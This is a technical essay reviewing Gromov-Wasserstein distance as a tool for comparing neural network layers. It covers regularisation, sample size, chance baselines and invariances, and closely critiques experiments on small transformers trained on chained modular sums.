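$$\min_\pi \; \text{mismatch}(\pi) + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

KL measures how far π is from π₀, which is the uniform coupling if all inputs have equal weight. The penalty is then zero for the uniform coupling and ε log n for a one-to-one matching, so it favours couplings that spread each input's weight over many partners. The penalty also lets the program solve each transport problem with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which alternately rescales the rows and columns of a table until they have the right sums. The algorithm runs well on graphics processors. The penalty doesn't make the problem convex, as Kravtsova points out, so local minima remain possible.

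The penalty also changes the computed distance. The regularised distance from a layer to itself is above zero, and for the 3-4-5 triangle it rises towards 8.0 as ε grows. Zhang, Goldfeld and colleagues (2022) proved in *Gromov-Wasserstein Distances* that, with squared Euclidean distances, the gap between the regularised and exact values is of order ε log(1/ε). Whether a given ε is small depends on the layer, because if all distances grow tenfold, ε must grow a hundredfold to have the same effect. A single ε for a whole network can therefore have almost no effect in the residual stream but dominate the result among attention weights, unless the researcher rescales the distances first.

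One correction is to subtract half of each layer's regularised distance to itself. Houry and colleagues proved that for a broad class of distances, including Euclidean ones, the corrected value is never negative and is zero for isometric sets. But if ε is too large, it can also be zero for sets with different shapes.

They also developed a much faster solver that uses the same points uᵢ and vⱼ as the proof of concavity. It alternates between finding a matrix that aligns the two sets of points and solving an ordinary regularised transport problem between the aligned sets. It never stores a full n-by-n table, so its memory use grows in proportion to n, while its running time grows in proportion to n². One version starts with a coarse sample of the points. On a laptop with a small graphics card, this version matched two sets of 10,000 points in 5 seconds and two sets of 100,000 points in 196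 seconds. The standard entropic method took 426 seconds to match the sets of 10,000.

These speeds were measured on 3D shapes, for which 20 coordinates per point kept 80 to 90% of the variance. Activations that vary in hundreds of directions would probably lose more. Most layer comparisons use far fewer inputs, and their computing time depends mainly on the number of comparisons. The 93 layers in the small transformer of Gao and colleagues form 4,278 pairs, each of which needs its own search and restarts. With a few hundred inputs, the unregularised method is fast enough that there is little reason to accept the bias from regularisation.

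### How many inputs are enough

A researcher usually wants to know about all restaurant reviews, say, and not just the 300 on a list. Zhang and colleagues worked out how fast the squared GW distance between two samples approaches the value for the full distributions, again for squared Euclidean distances. If d is the smaller of the two dimensions, the expected error shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{-2/\max(d,\,4)},$$

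with an extra logarithmic factor when d is exactly 4. They also proved that no better rate holds in general. The table shows the consequences for several values of d.

| Smaller dimension | Error shrinks as | Increase in inputs needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| 32 | n^(−1/16) | 65,536 times |
| 128 | n^(−1/64) | about 10¹⁹ times |
| 768 | n^(−1/384) | about 10¹¹⁵ times |

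If activations filled 768 dimensions, going from 300 inputs to 3,000 would reduce the error by less than 1%. In practice the error can fall faster, because activations often lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons, and Peyré's version of the bound depends on this intrinsic dimension. The theory also assumes a separate random sample for each layer, whereas researchers pass the same inputs through both, so two isometric layers have a distance of exactly zero whichever inputs are used. Regularisation improves the rate to n^(−1/2) in every dimension, but this is the rate for estimating the regularised distance, which is a biased approximation of the original distance.

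High dimension also makes unrelated layers look alike. Suppose the activations in two layers are independent random numbers from a normal distribution. In 768 dimensions, the distances between inputs average about 39, with a standard deviation of only about 1, so both layers look like sets of equally spaced points. After division by the mean distance, the squared mismatch under the fixed correspondence is about 0.0013, and the GW distance can be no higher. In 32 dimensions, the same calculation gives about 0.032. The wide layers therefore appear about 25 times closer than the narrow ones, even though both pairs are unrelated.

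### Comparing a score with chance

Other similarity measures have a related problem. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) generated pairs of unrelated representations with widths of 128 to 2,048 dimensions and 128 to 4,096 inputs. CKA scores for these pairs were well above zero and rose with the ratio of width to number of inputs. RSA and the Procrustes distance also depended on width. The share of nearest neighbours that two representations have in common was much less affected, because its chance level depends on the number of neighbours counted, not on width. The researchers also found a bias in studies that compare many pairs of layers and report the best score, since the highest chance score rises with the number of pairs.

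Their remedy is to measure the chance level directly. They shuffle the inputs in one representation, so that each activation is paired with the wrong input, and recalculate the score. After 200 shuffles they set a threshold τ that chance exceeds at most 5% of the time. For a score s with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

For example, a CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. When a study reports the best score among many layer pairs, each shuffle must apply to all layers of one model at once, and the threshold comes from the best score in each shuffled run. This correction removed most of the apparent growth in CKA between image and language models as the models get larger.

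Gröger and colleagues didn't test the GW distance, and their method cannot calibrate it because shuffling the inputs leaves the true GW distance unchanged. All 200 shuffled values would equal the original. If a program returns different values, the variation comes from its search for the best matching. Starting that search from the fixed correspondence after a shuffle is the same as starting it from a random matching.

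A null comparison for GW has to disturb the geometry of a layer instead. One option is to shuffle each neuron's activations across the inputs, independently of the other neurons. This preserves the layer's width and each neuron's spread but destroys how neurons vary together. If the real layer is no closer to its partner than these shuffled versions are, the small distance reflects width and spread alone. This test is easier to pass than the one Gröger and colleagues set for CKA, because any two layers with some clustering might pass, even if they cluster different inputs.

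### A practical procedure

These results suggest the following way to compare the layers of a network:

1. Choose inputs of the kind that the conclusion is meant to cover, and pass the same list through every layer. Repeat the analysis on a second list with no inputs in common, and trust only the patterns that appear in both.
2. Reduce each input to one vector in the same way at every layer. Averaging over tokens handles texts of different lengths but discards word order, while joining the token vectors keeps the order but requires a common length. Treating every token as a separate point gives larger sets, but tokens from one text are not independent, so any shuffling should respect the grouping.
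3. Use Euclidean distance unless there is a reason not to. Squared distances give more influence to outliers, and cosine distance ignores the length of the vectors.
4. Divide each distance matrix by its mean, and report the original means separately so that changes in scale remain visible.
5. For up to a few thousand inputs, use the conditional gradient method without regularisation. For larger sets use an entropic solver, state ε relative to the rescaled distances, and check that halving it doesn't change the order of the layer pairs.
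6. Start from the fixed correspondence, the uniform coupling, the profile matching and at least ten random matchings. Keep the lowest value, and report it with the profile lower bound and the mismatch under the fixed correspondence.
7. Compare the GW distance with values from scrambled layers, and calibrate CKA or another fixed-correspondence score on the same activations by shuffling inputs. If GW is small but the calibrated score is near zero, the layers may have similar shapes while arranging the inputs differently.

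## From similar geometry to similar function

A GW distance describes how two activation sets differ in shape. Concluding from it that two layers compute the same function takes a further argument. Gao and colleagues give its parts in different places, and in order they run as follows:

1. Each layer is a function of the network's input, and its activation set holds that function's values on the listed inputs.
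2. A small GW distance means that some isometry, together with some reassignment of the inputs, carries one set of values nearly onto the other.
3. Isometries and reassignments make no difference to what a layer computes.
4. Two layers at a small GW distance therefore compute the same function on these inputs.
5. A large distance between neighbouring layers marks the point where a new function begins.

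Step 1 is a definition. Step 2 follows from Mémoli's theorem when the distance is exactly zero. When the distance is small but not zero, "nearly" refers to an average over pairs of inputs, which can hide changes to a small share of the pairs. Suppose a layer moves 1% of the inputs so that their distances to all the others change by δ. Only about 2% of pairs are affected, so the squared distance is at most 0.02δ². A layer that picks out a rare kind of input can therefore be close in Gromov-Wasserstein distance to the layer before it.

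Most of the trouble is in steps 3 and 5.

### Four inputs and five layers

Suppose a network's input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each either 1 or −1. A layer that holds (x₁, x₂) places the four possible inputs at the corners of a square. The table compares this layer with five others. The third column gives the squared GW distance after each distance matrix is divided by its mean, and the last column lists what a linear probe can read from the second layer.

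| Second layer | Squared GW | Squared GW, rescaled | Linearly readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square rotated by 45° | 0 | 0 | x₁ and x₂ |
| x₁ stretched threefold | 7.06 | 0.09 | x₁ and x₂ |
| x₁ stretched tenfold | 155.6 | 0.22 | x₁ and x₂ |
| x₁ alone | 1.17 | 0.31 | x₁ |
| Whether the signs differ | 1.17 | 0.31 | whether the signs differ |

A rotation can affect what a network computes even though the next layer's weights can undo it, which is the usual reason for ignoring rotations. Suppose the next step takes the absolute value of each neuron. This sends all four inputs in the original square to (1, 1), which destroys the information that distinguished them. If the square is rotated first, the same step sends the inputs whose signs agree to (√2, 0) and the others to (0, √2), so the output shows whether the signs differ, which is the exclusive-or function. The rotation makes this possible,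 but its GW distance is zero, and the whole change appears at the absolute-value step. Klabunde and colleagues note that rotation also matters for word embeddings built so that each axis has a meaning, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark". A measure suits a pair of layers only if the changes it ignores are harmless for those layers.

*Revisiting invariances and introducing priors in Gromov-Wasserstein distances* (2023) proposes a variant, augmented GW, that puts a price on rotation. It uses two couplings, one between inputs and one between neurons, and minimises

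$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{GW}(\gamma^{s}) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{COOT}(\gamma^{s},\gamma^{v}).$$

The first term is the ordinary GW mismatch. The second compares the activation values themselves, after γˢ matches the inputs and γᵛ matches the neurons. With α below 1, reordering the neurons still leaves the distance unchanged, but a general rotation does not. Reassigning the inputs also leaves it unchanged, which causes the more serious problem.

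The last two rows of the table show why. One layer keeps x₁ and discards x₂, while the other keeps only the exclusive or. Knowing x₁ doesn't help predict the exclusive or. But each layer maps two inputs to one point and the other two to a point 2 away, so the GW distance between the layers is zero. The augmented GW distance is also zero if each layer stores its value in a single neuron as 1 or −1. Linear CKA, which pairs each input with itself, is zero too, but a CKA score of zero means no similarity.

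The GW distance between two layers can also be zero when clusters have traded places. Suppose a one-neuron layer puts complaints about food at 0, complaints about service at 1 and praise at 5, with all three clusters equally large and equally spread. A threshold at 3 separates praise from complaints. If a later layer swaps praise with the service complaints, the GW distance between the layers is zero, but praise now sits at 1, between the two kinds of complaint, and no single threshold can separate it.

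Stretching causes the opposite error. A probe that reads x₁ from the original square also works on the stretched one once its weight is divided by 3, so the linearly readable information is unchanged. Yet the unscaled distance is 7.06, six times the distance to the exclusive-or layer, which discards half the information and computes something new. Rescaling puts these two layers in a more sensible order. But as the stretch grows, the rescaled distance rises towards 0.31, the value for discarding x₂ altogether, so a layer that keeps x₂ on a small scale becomes almost indistinguishable by GW distance from one that deletes it.

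Another weakness of step 5 is that layers can change gradually, without any jump. If twelve successive blocks hold the same shape at sizes 1 to 12, each is at an unsquared distance of 1 from its neighbour, and the first and last are 11 apart. A clustering program set to find two groups will still put a boundary somewhere between them.

There is a little evidence on each side about how often reassignment matters in real networks. Gao and colleagues plotted the couplings for 16 Yelp reviews and five randomly chosen pairs of BERT blocks, and found that the GW coupling generally matched reviews to other reviews instead of to themselves. They take this as a reason to prefer GW to measures that need a fixed matching. It is also a reason for caution, because the distance then compares one review's position in the first block with a different review's position in the second. Some of these couplings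 may also be local minima, since 16 points have about 21 trillion possible matchings and the solver is approximate.

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* compares GW with CKA over all pairs of layers, using 256 inputs and distance matrices divided by their means. The two are strongly anti-correlated, so pairs with high CKA tend to have low GW distance. CKA matches each input to itself, so GW's freedom to reassign inputs can't have changed the overall pattern much here. GW distance also grows with the number of layers between the pair, as expected if representations drift gradually.

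### The sine and its square

Gao and colleagues want the layers sin(x) and sin²(x) to count as similar under GW distance. Whether they do depends on the inputs and the scaling, for a reason that has little to do with squaring.

Let x be spread evenly over a full cycle. Because sin²(x) = (1 − cos 2x)/2, and cos 2x has the same distribution as sin(x), the values of sin²(x) are distributed like those of sin(x), halved and shifted by 1/2. The shift doesn't change the distances between values, so the squared GW distance of 0.25 is due entirely to the difference in size. Dividing each layer's distances by their mean reduces the GW distance to zero, so the two layers are identical under the rescaled measure.

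It reaches this result by matching the wrong inputs. For example, the optimal coupling links x = 0 in the first layer, where the sine is 0, to x = π/4 in the second, where the squared sine is ½, even though the squared sine is also 0 at x = 0. With each input matched to itself, the rescaled mismatch is 0.85, not far below the 1.03 for sin(x) and sin(7x), which are practically unrelated. The GW distance from sin(x) to either sin(7x) or cos(x) is also zero, even without rescaling, because all three functions take the same values equally often.

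When x is restricted to the first quarter of the cycle, from 0 to π/2, the relation between the layers becomes tighter, because the sine and its square now determine each other. Yet the rescaled GW distance rises above zero (to 0.08 at most), because the sine's values now cluster near 1 while those of its square cluster near both 0 and 1. GW measures whether the two sets of values have the same distribution up to an isometry, which can be true of unrelated functions and false of functions that determine each other.

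Linear CKA does no better on this example. It is exactly zero over the full cycle because the sine and its square are uncorrelated. Detecting that one layer is a nonlinear function of another requires a method that fits such a function, like the nonlinear probes that Gao and colleagues use when the target is known.

### GW as a screening tool

Gao and colleagues make the modest claim that the distance "highlights specific layers for further investigations". On this reading, GW is a screening test and can be useful even with a fair number of errors.

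The two kinds of error have different consequences, though. If a layer merely stretches its input and GW flags it, a researcher spends some time on it and finds nothing interesting. If a layer rotates its input into a useful position or regroups the inputs, GW does not flag it, and the change may never be noticed. Reporting the mismatch under the fixed correspondence next to the GW distance catches regrouped inputs, but neither measure detects rotations. Finding them requires tests that intervene on the network, or at least an examination of how the next nonlinear step uses the coordinates.

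### One function, many geometries

The examples so far are hand-made, and such cases might not arise in trained networks. A few recent papers study more generally how closely a network's function and its internal geometry are related.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies a linear network with one hidden layer, ŷ = W₂W₁x, whose hidden activations are h = W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations to Qh but leaves the output the same for every input, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel.

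In the square example, let W₁ leave the inputs as they are and let W₂ add them, so the network computes x₁ + x₂. If Q triples the first coordinate, the new readout multiplies it by ⅓ before adding. The network still computes the same sum, but its hidden layer is now the stretched square, at a squared GW distance of 7.06 from the original. If we instead keep the original hidden layer and change the readout from a sum to a difference, the network computes a different function, although the GW distance between the hidden layers is zero.

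Braun and colleagues work out every choice of weights that minimises the training error. Q can vary among these solutions, and the hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as the readout cancels it. This leaves so much freedom that, for a task of placing items in a hierarchy, they could pick a perfect solution whose hidden activations trace the outline of an elephant. Requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noise in the inputs doesn't remove this freedom.

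Robustness to noise in the weights does. If the readout weights are noisy, the resulting error grows with the size of the hidden activations. If the first layer's weights are noisy, the error grows with the size of the readout weights that amplify it. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\|W_1X\|^2 + \|W_2\|^2 + c\right),$$

where P is the number of training inputs, X is the matrix of those inputs and c doesn't depend on which solution one picks. Take a network with one hidden neuron that computes y = 4x, with inputs of average squared size 1. If the first weight is q, the second must be 4/q, and the two costs add up to q² + 16/q². This is 17 for q = 1, 8 for q = 2 and 17 again for q = 4. The minimum is at q = 2 or q = −2, so the scale is fixed and only a reflection is left open. In wider networks the best solutions are likewise unique up to a rotation or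 reflection of the hidden layer, since these change neither cost.

The paper states its results for tables of dot products between hidden activations, and for RSA and linear prediction, not for GW. They extend to GW because the dot products determine all the distances between activations. Two noise-robust networks trained on the same data therefore have hidden layers at GW distance zero.

But the theorem goes from function to geometry, and step 4 of the argument needs the reverse. The reverse fails even among noise-robust networks, because rotating the target outputs or swapping their columns doesn't change the hidden geometry in the theorem. Two networks that give opposite labels to every review can therefore have identical hidden geometry.

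Nonlinear networks can also change their hidden geometry without changing their output. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then altered it so that the hidden activations of 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted labels stayed the same across the training set. Less drastic changes preserve the output exactly, such as adding neurons with zero outgoing weights, or duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. Duplicating a neuron has the same effect on distances as stretching its axis by √2. In tests on networks trained from eight random starts, the versions with extra, duplicated or rescaled neurons lost accuracy faster under weight noise than the originals. Duplication did less harm because the noise in the copies partly averages out. Training methods that favour small weights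 may therefore push real networks towards the constrained solutions, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data without decrypting it, is an extreme case. *Representation biases* (2025) points out that each encrypted step, once decrypted, matches a step of the original calculation, although the visible patterns are designed to reveal nothing. The method is generally too slow for practical use, and the paper suggests that such heavy computation may be one reason real networks use simpler formats.

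### A theorem in the right direction

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) derives functional similarity from representational similarity. Its definitions use conditional mutual information, I(A; B | C), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B when C is already known. Two representations Z₁ and Z₂ are functionally similar for a task Y when neither adds information about Y to the other, meaning that I(Y; Z₁ | Z₂) and I(Y; Z₂ | Z₁) are both zero. They are representationally similar if the same holds with the input X in place of Y. When the input determines a task's answer, any information about the answer is also information about the input, so representational similarity implies functional similarity for every such task. The converse fails because two layers can carry the same information about the task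 but different information about the rest of the input.

These definitions allow unlimited computing power to extract the information. A second version restricts the extraction to a chosen family of maps, such as rotations or affine maps. The score from Z₁ to Z₂ is the share of variance in Z₂ that the best map from the family recovers,

$$S(Z_1 \to Z_2) = 1 - \frac{\min_{\psi}\,\mathrm{MSE}(Z_2, \psi(Z_1))}{\mathrm{Var}(Z_2)},$$

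and the overall score is the lower of the two directions. For the square and its threefold stretch, the score is 1 if the family contains all affine maps and 0.8 if it contains only rotations with uniform scaling. How similar two layers are thus depends on what the reader of the layers is able to do. The implication from representational to functional similarity still holds, provided that applying two maps from the family in a row gives another map in the family.

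Almudévar and Ortega tested this on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models. For each pair, they used model stitching and divided the stitched network's accuracy by the original accuracy. As the representational score approached 1, the chance that this ratio exceeded 0.95 also approached 1. Many pairs with low representational scores had high ratios too, as the theory allows. The experiments didn't include transformers.

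The theorem doesn't cover GW, because every definition in it pairs an input's activation in one layer with the same input's activation in the other. For x₁ and the exclusive or, I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) is one bit, so the two layers are dissimilar by this definition even though their GW distance is zero. GW is also symmetric, so it can't show which of two layers has lost information. A layer's output can always be computed from its input, but the input often can't be computed from the output.

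The theorem applies when the mismatch is zero under the fixed correspondence, because some rigid motion then carries each input's activation in one layer to the same input's activation in the other. The layers are therefore representationally similar for the family of rigid motions, and so functionally similar for every task. Zero mismatch under the fixed correspondence is a much better basis for step 4 than a GW distance of zero, and checking it requires only the two distance matrices.

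### Identical activations, different training

Even identical activations don't determine everything a researcher might mean by function. *The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) considers how training would change a network's output layer, or head. For a single example, the gradient of the head's weights is the product of the activation a entering the head and the output error e. The dot product of two such gradients is therefore (a·a′)(e·e′), which depends on errors as well as activations.

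Suppose two tasks share the same network up to the head. One sorts images into cats and dogs, the other sorts the same images into cars and ships, and a shared output layer has one position for each of the four labels. The tasks' error vectors, e and e′, are nonzero in different positions, so e·e′ is always zero. The two tasks therefore have identical activations but perpendicular gradients for the head's weights. Sweeney measures this with Fisher alignment, a cosine between the two tasks' average squared gradients, which is 0 for this pair and 1 for a task compared with itself. Any measure that depends only on activations must give both comparisons the same score.

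This theorem applies directly to GW. It requires a score between −1 and 1 computed from activations on a shared list of inputs, and 1/(1 + GW) is such a score.

Sweeney also tested the effect in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt ended in the words "The answer is", and the tasks differed only in the words used for the two answers, such as Yes and No or True and False, so the activations before the answer were identical. Sweeney then tried to predict which task would be best to train on first. A score based only on activations was right 20% of the time, which is chance, while a method that also used the errors was right 66.7% of the time. On 100 ordinary text domains, however, activations alone did as well as the combined method, at 46.3% against 45.7%.

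The result matters most to anyone who wants to predict the effects of fine-tuning from GW distances. It doesn't refute Gao and colleagues' definition, under which two layers with identical activations on a given set of inputs compute the same function on those inputs. It concerns only the output head, not the boundaries between hidden layers.

### When a hard task fixes the geometry

The most favourable theory comes from neuroscience, where researchers study why separately trained networks, and even brains, end up with similar representations. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) distinguishes two degrees of similarity. Two layers are weakly aligned if an affine map can turn one layer's activations into the other's without losing information. They are strongly aligned if their individual neurons match, up to reordering and, for some kinds of network, rescaling.

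They prove that weak alignment at two adjacent layers forces strong alignment at the earlier one, as long as the task uses every neuron there. The reasoning is easiest to follow for networks that use the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron's output bends where the ReLU's input crosses zero. If the next layer depends on that neuron, the bend remains there and an affine map can't remove it, so the other network must have a neuron that bends in the same place. When the task needs only some of the neurons, at least a fraction m/d of the layer's neurons must match, where m is the fewest neurons that layer needs to solve the task and d is its width.

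A second theorem assumes agreement only at the last layer. If two networks match there up to an affine map, and neither contains redundant neurons, then strong alignment spreads backwards one layer at a time, except in a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights. Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions for networks that agree only roughly. They leave open whether trained networks are free enough of redundancy and whether training might steer networks towards the exceptions.

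The paper covers RSA and CKA but not GW, so applying it to GW is again an extension. Raw RSA and CKA scores can differ arbitrarily between networks that do the same thing, because duplicated neurons and unequal scaling change the similarities between inputs. They also change the distances that GW uses. In ReLU networks, strongly aligned layers can scale each neuron differently, so they can be far apart in GW distance. With softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, the theorem fixes every neuron's scale. Before the nonlinear step, strongly aligned layers without duplicates then differ only in the order of their neurons, so the GW distance between them at that point is zero.

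Like the noise result of Braun and colleagues, this theory supports inferences from function to geometry. A large distance between two networks would therefore be a sign that they solve a task differently, if both were free of redundancy and the scales were comparable. The theory doesn't apply to successive layers of a single network, because they are stages of one solution rather than separate solutions to the same task. The guarantee is even weaker for transformers. Strong alignment holds for the MLP's hidden neurons and, in a modified form, for attention heads, but the residual stream is aligned only up to an affine map. Such a map can stretch some directions and not others, so even transformers that are equivalent under the theory may have residual streams that are a large GW distance apart.

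## Experiments on networks whose intermediate functions are known

Testing whether the GW distance finds a network's functional parts requires a network whose parts are already known. Gao and colleagues made one by training a small transformer to do arithmetic in fixed stages, and they trained two others on similar sums for comparison.

### The sums and the three networks

The simpler task is a single modular sum. The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, each from 0 to 58, and has to give the remainder when a + b is divided by 59. The harder task chains three such sums:

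$$c_1=(a+b)\bmod 59,\qquad c_2=(c_1+b)\bmod 31,\qquad c=(c_2+b)\bmod 17.$$

For a = 40 and b = 30, the sum is 70, so c₁ is 11. Adding b to c₁ gives 41, so c₂ is 10. Adding b to c₂ gives 40, so the final answer c is 6.

Model 0 has one transformer block and learns the single sum. Models L and E have three blocks each and learn the chained sums. Model E is trained end to end on only a, b and the correct value of c, so it can compute c in any way that works. Model L is trained one block at a time. Its first block learns to predict c₁ and b through a temporary linear layer. The researchers then remove that layer, freeze the block and train the second block on its output to predict c₂ and b. The third block learns c in the same way. The first two blocks have to pass b on because the next sum uses it. All three networks reach 100% accuracy.

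There are 59², or 3,481, possible inputs, though the paper also gives the total as 3,600. The networks trained on 80% of the inputs for 26,000 epochs. Their design follows earlier work on modular addition. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) describes the usual version, which has the same width, number of heads and MLP size but adds modulo 113. The input is three tokens (the two numbers and an equals sign), and the network outputs its answer at the equals sign.

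### Distances to the known results

Gao and colleagues measured the GW distance from each of Model L's 93 layers to each of c₁, c₂ and c. They used a random sample of 1,000 inputs, which cut each computation from 2 minutes to 5 seconds. At that speed, a map of all 4,278 pairs of layers would take about six hours instead of six days.

The layer closest to c₁ was the output of block 1, at a distance of 0.02, and the layer closest to c₂ was the output of block 2, at 0.03. Training had put c₁ and c₂ at those layers. A random choice among 93 layers would rarely get both right, so the distance seems to reflect something that training produced. It didn't locate c, which was about 0.04 from nine layers, including the outputs of blocks 2 and 3.

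It is hard to tell whether 0.02 is small, because Gao and colleagues don't state how they scaled the distances or how they turned c₁, c₂ and c into points. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, which uses the same software library, divides each distance matrix by its mean, and Gao and colleagues may have done something similar. If they had used the numbers 0 to 58 for c₁ without rescaling, its distance matrix would have a root mean square of 24.1. By Mémoli's lower bound, a layer could then be within 0.02 of c₁ only if the root mean square of its own distance matrix was between about 23.9 and 24.2. That would take luck, as would similarly close matches to 12.6 for c₂ and 6.9 for c.

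How the targets are coded matters just as much. The values can lie on a number line, so that 3 is closer to 4 than to 40, or they can be one-hot coded, which gives each value its own coordinate and puts any two different values the same distance apart. The table compares the reported distances with those from a layer with no structure, in which all 1,000 inputs are equally far from one another. The comparison assumes that each distance matrix is divided by its mean.

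| Target | Reported minimum | Unstructured layer, one-hot target | Unstructured layer, number-line target |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | 0.02 | 0.017 | 0.50 |
| c₂ | 0.03 | 0.033 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.04 | 0.062 | 0.50 |

The reported distances would be impressively small with a number line, but with one-hot coding an unstructured layer would score the same as the best layers for c₁ and c₂, to two decimal places. Even a layer that encoded c₁ and b perfectly, both one-hot and equally strong, would have a squared mismatch with c₁ of about 0.010 when each input is matched to itself. Two decimal places are too few to distinguish that layer reliably from an unstructured one.

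A more basic problem is that, over the full set of 3,481 inputs, GW can't tell c₁ from a or b, whatever the coding and scaling. Each of the three takes every value from 0 to 58 exactly 59 times, so reordering the inputs turns the distance matrix of c₁ into that of a or b, and GW ignores the order of the inputs. Every layer is therefore exactly as far from c₁ as from a, b or (a − b) mod 59, which Model L was never trained to calculate. In a random sample of 1,000 the counts vary a little, so the distances only roughly agree. The 0.02 therefore shows only that block 1's output is shaped somewhat like a quantity with 59 equally common values, not that block 1 has added the two numbers. A measure that matches each input to itself can tell these quantities apart; linear CKA between one-hot c₁ and one-hot a, for example, is zero over the full set.

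The ranking also shows signs of noise. The input of block 2 is the same activations as the output of block 1, so c₁ and c₂ should each have at least two equally close layers, but the paper lists one for each. Gao and colleagues may have left out the duplicates, or each computation may have drawn its own sample. Repeating the sampling would show how stable the ranking is, but they report no repeats for the modular sums. *Model Alignment Search* (2025), which compares networks trained on number tasks, also samples 1,000 activation vectors but draws them 10 times and averages the RSA scores.

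### What the probes found

Because the intermediate results are known, Gao and colleagues could also train probes to predict them. They conclude that GW "can be a reliable alternative to the probes", but the two methods agree less than this suggests. In Model L, a linear probe predicts c₁ perfectly from the output of block 1 and from 21 other layers, including all the queries, keys and values of block 2. GW identifies only the output of block 1. This difference is unsurprising, because stretching changes a layer's shape without making c₁ harder to predict.

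GW and the linear probe disagree about which layers hold the final answer, c. A linear probe predicts c perfectly from only two layers, one of which is the output of block 3. So at least seven of the nine layers closest to c by GW distance, including the output of block 2, don't hold it in a linearly readable form. Searching for the final answer with GW alone would leave nine candidate layers and no way to choose between them.

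In Model E, by contrast, a linear probe cannot predict c₁ or c₂ well from any layer. The lowest error is 52% for c₁ and 93% for c₂, and the best layer for c₁ comes a block later than the best layer for c₂. Gao and colleagues took this as a sign that Model E might not compute any function of the two intermediate results. But a small two-layer network used as a probe predicts c₁ perfectly from the output of block 1 and from each of 15 other layers, and c₂ perfectly from the output of block 1 and from each of four others.

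It is still unclear whether Model E calculates c₁ and c₂, because both are functions of a and b, and a probe that can do some arithmetic could work them out from any layer that keeps a and b in a convenient form. The probe finds both in the output of block 1, but either block 1 or the probe might have calculated them. Gao and colleagues reply that the probe fails elsewhere, with only 1% accuracy for c₁ in many layers of block 3, about the 1.7% expected from guessing among 59 values. This shows that the probe can't produce c₁ from nothing, but a probe that calculates c₁ from a and b would also fail on layers that had lost them. A useful control would be to train the same probe on the embeddings of a and b, before any block has processed them.

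### The three groups in Model L

Gao and colleagues then set the known results aside and mapped the distances between all pairs of layers, as one would have to do for an ordinary network. In Model L they see three groups:

- layers 20 to 44, which resemble one another and layers 52 to 72
- layers 12 to 19, which resemble one another and layers 45 to 51
- the initial layers and the last few, which mostly resemble themselves

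They describe the ranges as rough, and point out that the number of groups equals the number of functions that Model L learned.

The positions of the groups don't fit this reading. Each block has 31 layers, so groups that followed the trained functions should change around layers 31 and 62. The ranges from 20 to 44 and from 52 to 72 each cross one of these boundaries.

Model 0's map suggests that the groups follow steps in the attention computation. The first large change comes at layers 13 to 16, which hold the four heads' attention scores, the products of queries and keys. Another comes at layers 17 to 20, where those scores become attention weights. If the layers are numbered from 0 and every block lists them in the same order, the same quantities appear 31 and 62 layers later in the other two blocks.

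| What the layers hold | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block input, queries, keys and values | 0–12 | 31–43 | 62–74 |
| Attention scores and weights | 13–20 | 44–51 | 75–82 |
| Head outputs, residual sums and MLP | 21–30 | 52–61 | 83–92 |

One group, layers 12 to 19 and 45 to 51, is almost exactly the attention scores and weights of the first two blocks. Another, layers 20 to 44 and 52 to 72, is almost everything between one block's attention weights and the next block's attention scores. Most of the map therefore groups layers by the kind of quantity they hold.

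The map puts layers 20 to 44 and layers 52 to 72 in the same group. This is a problem for the original reading even if a block needs several steps to compute its function, so that c₁ appears partway through block 1 and lasts until partway through block 2. Layers 20 to 44 would then hold c₁ and layers 52 to 72 would hold c₂, but these are different functions, and the purpose of the test was to tell them apart.

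Attention scores and weights could stand out even in an untrained network. With three tokens, a head's attention weights at the equals sign are three numbers that add up to 1, so they all lie in a flat triangle. The other layers have between 32 and 512 coordinates, so their points can be much closer to equally spaced. The architecture would also explain the pattern in the initial layers if Gao and colleagues recorded activations at the equals sign. Before the first attention step, that token has received nothing from a or b, so its activations are the same for every input and the distances between those layers are zero. Gao and colleagues interpret the jumps in Model 0 as evidence that attention does most of the computation. This may be true, but the difference in shape would produce jumps there anyway. A map of the same network before training would show how much of the pattern comes from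 learning, but the paper doesn't include one for the modular sums.

Architecture can't explain everything, though, because Models L and E have the same layers but different maps. In Model E, all layers from 64 onwards look alike, including the attention steps of block 3, and the distances are smaller overall. Gao and colleagues suggest that Model E learns most of what it needs in its earlier layers. The nonlinear probe gives a reason to doubt this, since it finds the final answer, c, in only 10 layers of the whole network. About 30 layers look alike from layer 64 onwards, so at least 19 of them don't yet hold c in a form the probe can use, and c appears within a region that the GW map shows as uniform.

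### Other measures on the same network

Gao and colleagues also mapped Model L with five other measures. RSA and CKA show groups at several levels, both within the attention steps and across blocks. Augmented GW, which also compares activation values, is most sensitive to the attention computations. RSM, which subtracts the distance matrices with each input matched to itself, highlights the last few layers of each block. Gao and colleagues say little about the fifth measure, a multi-scale intrinsic distance that gives a lower bound on GW.

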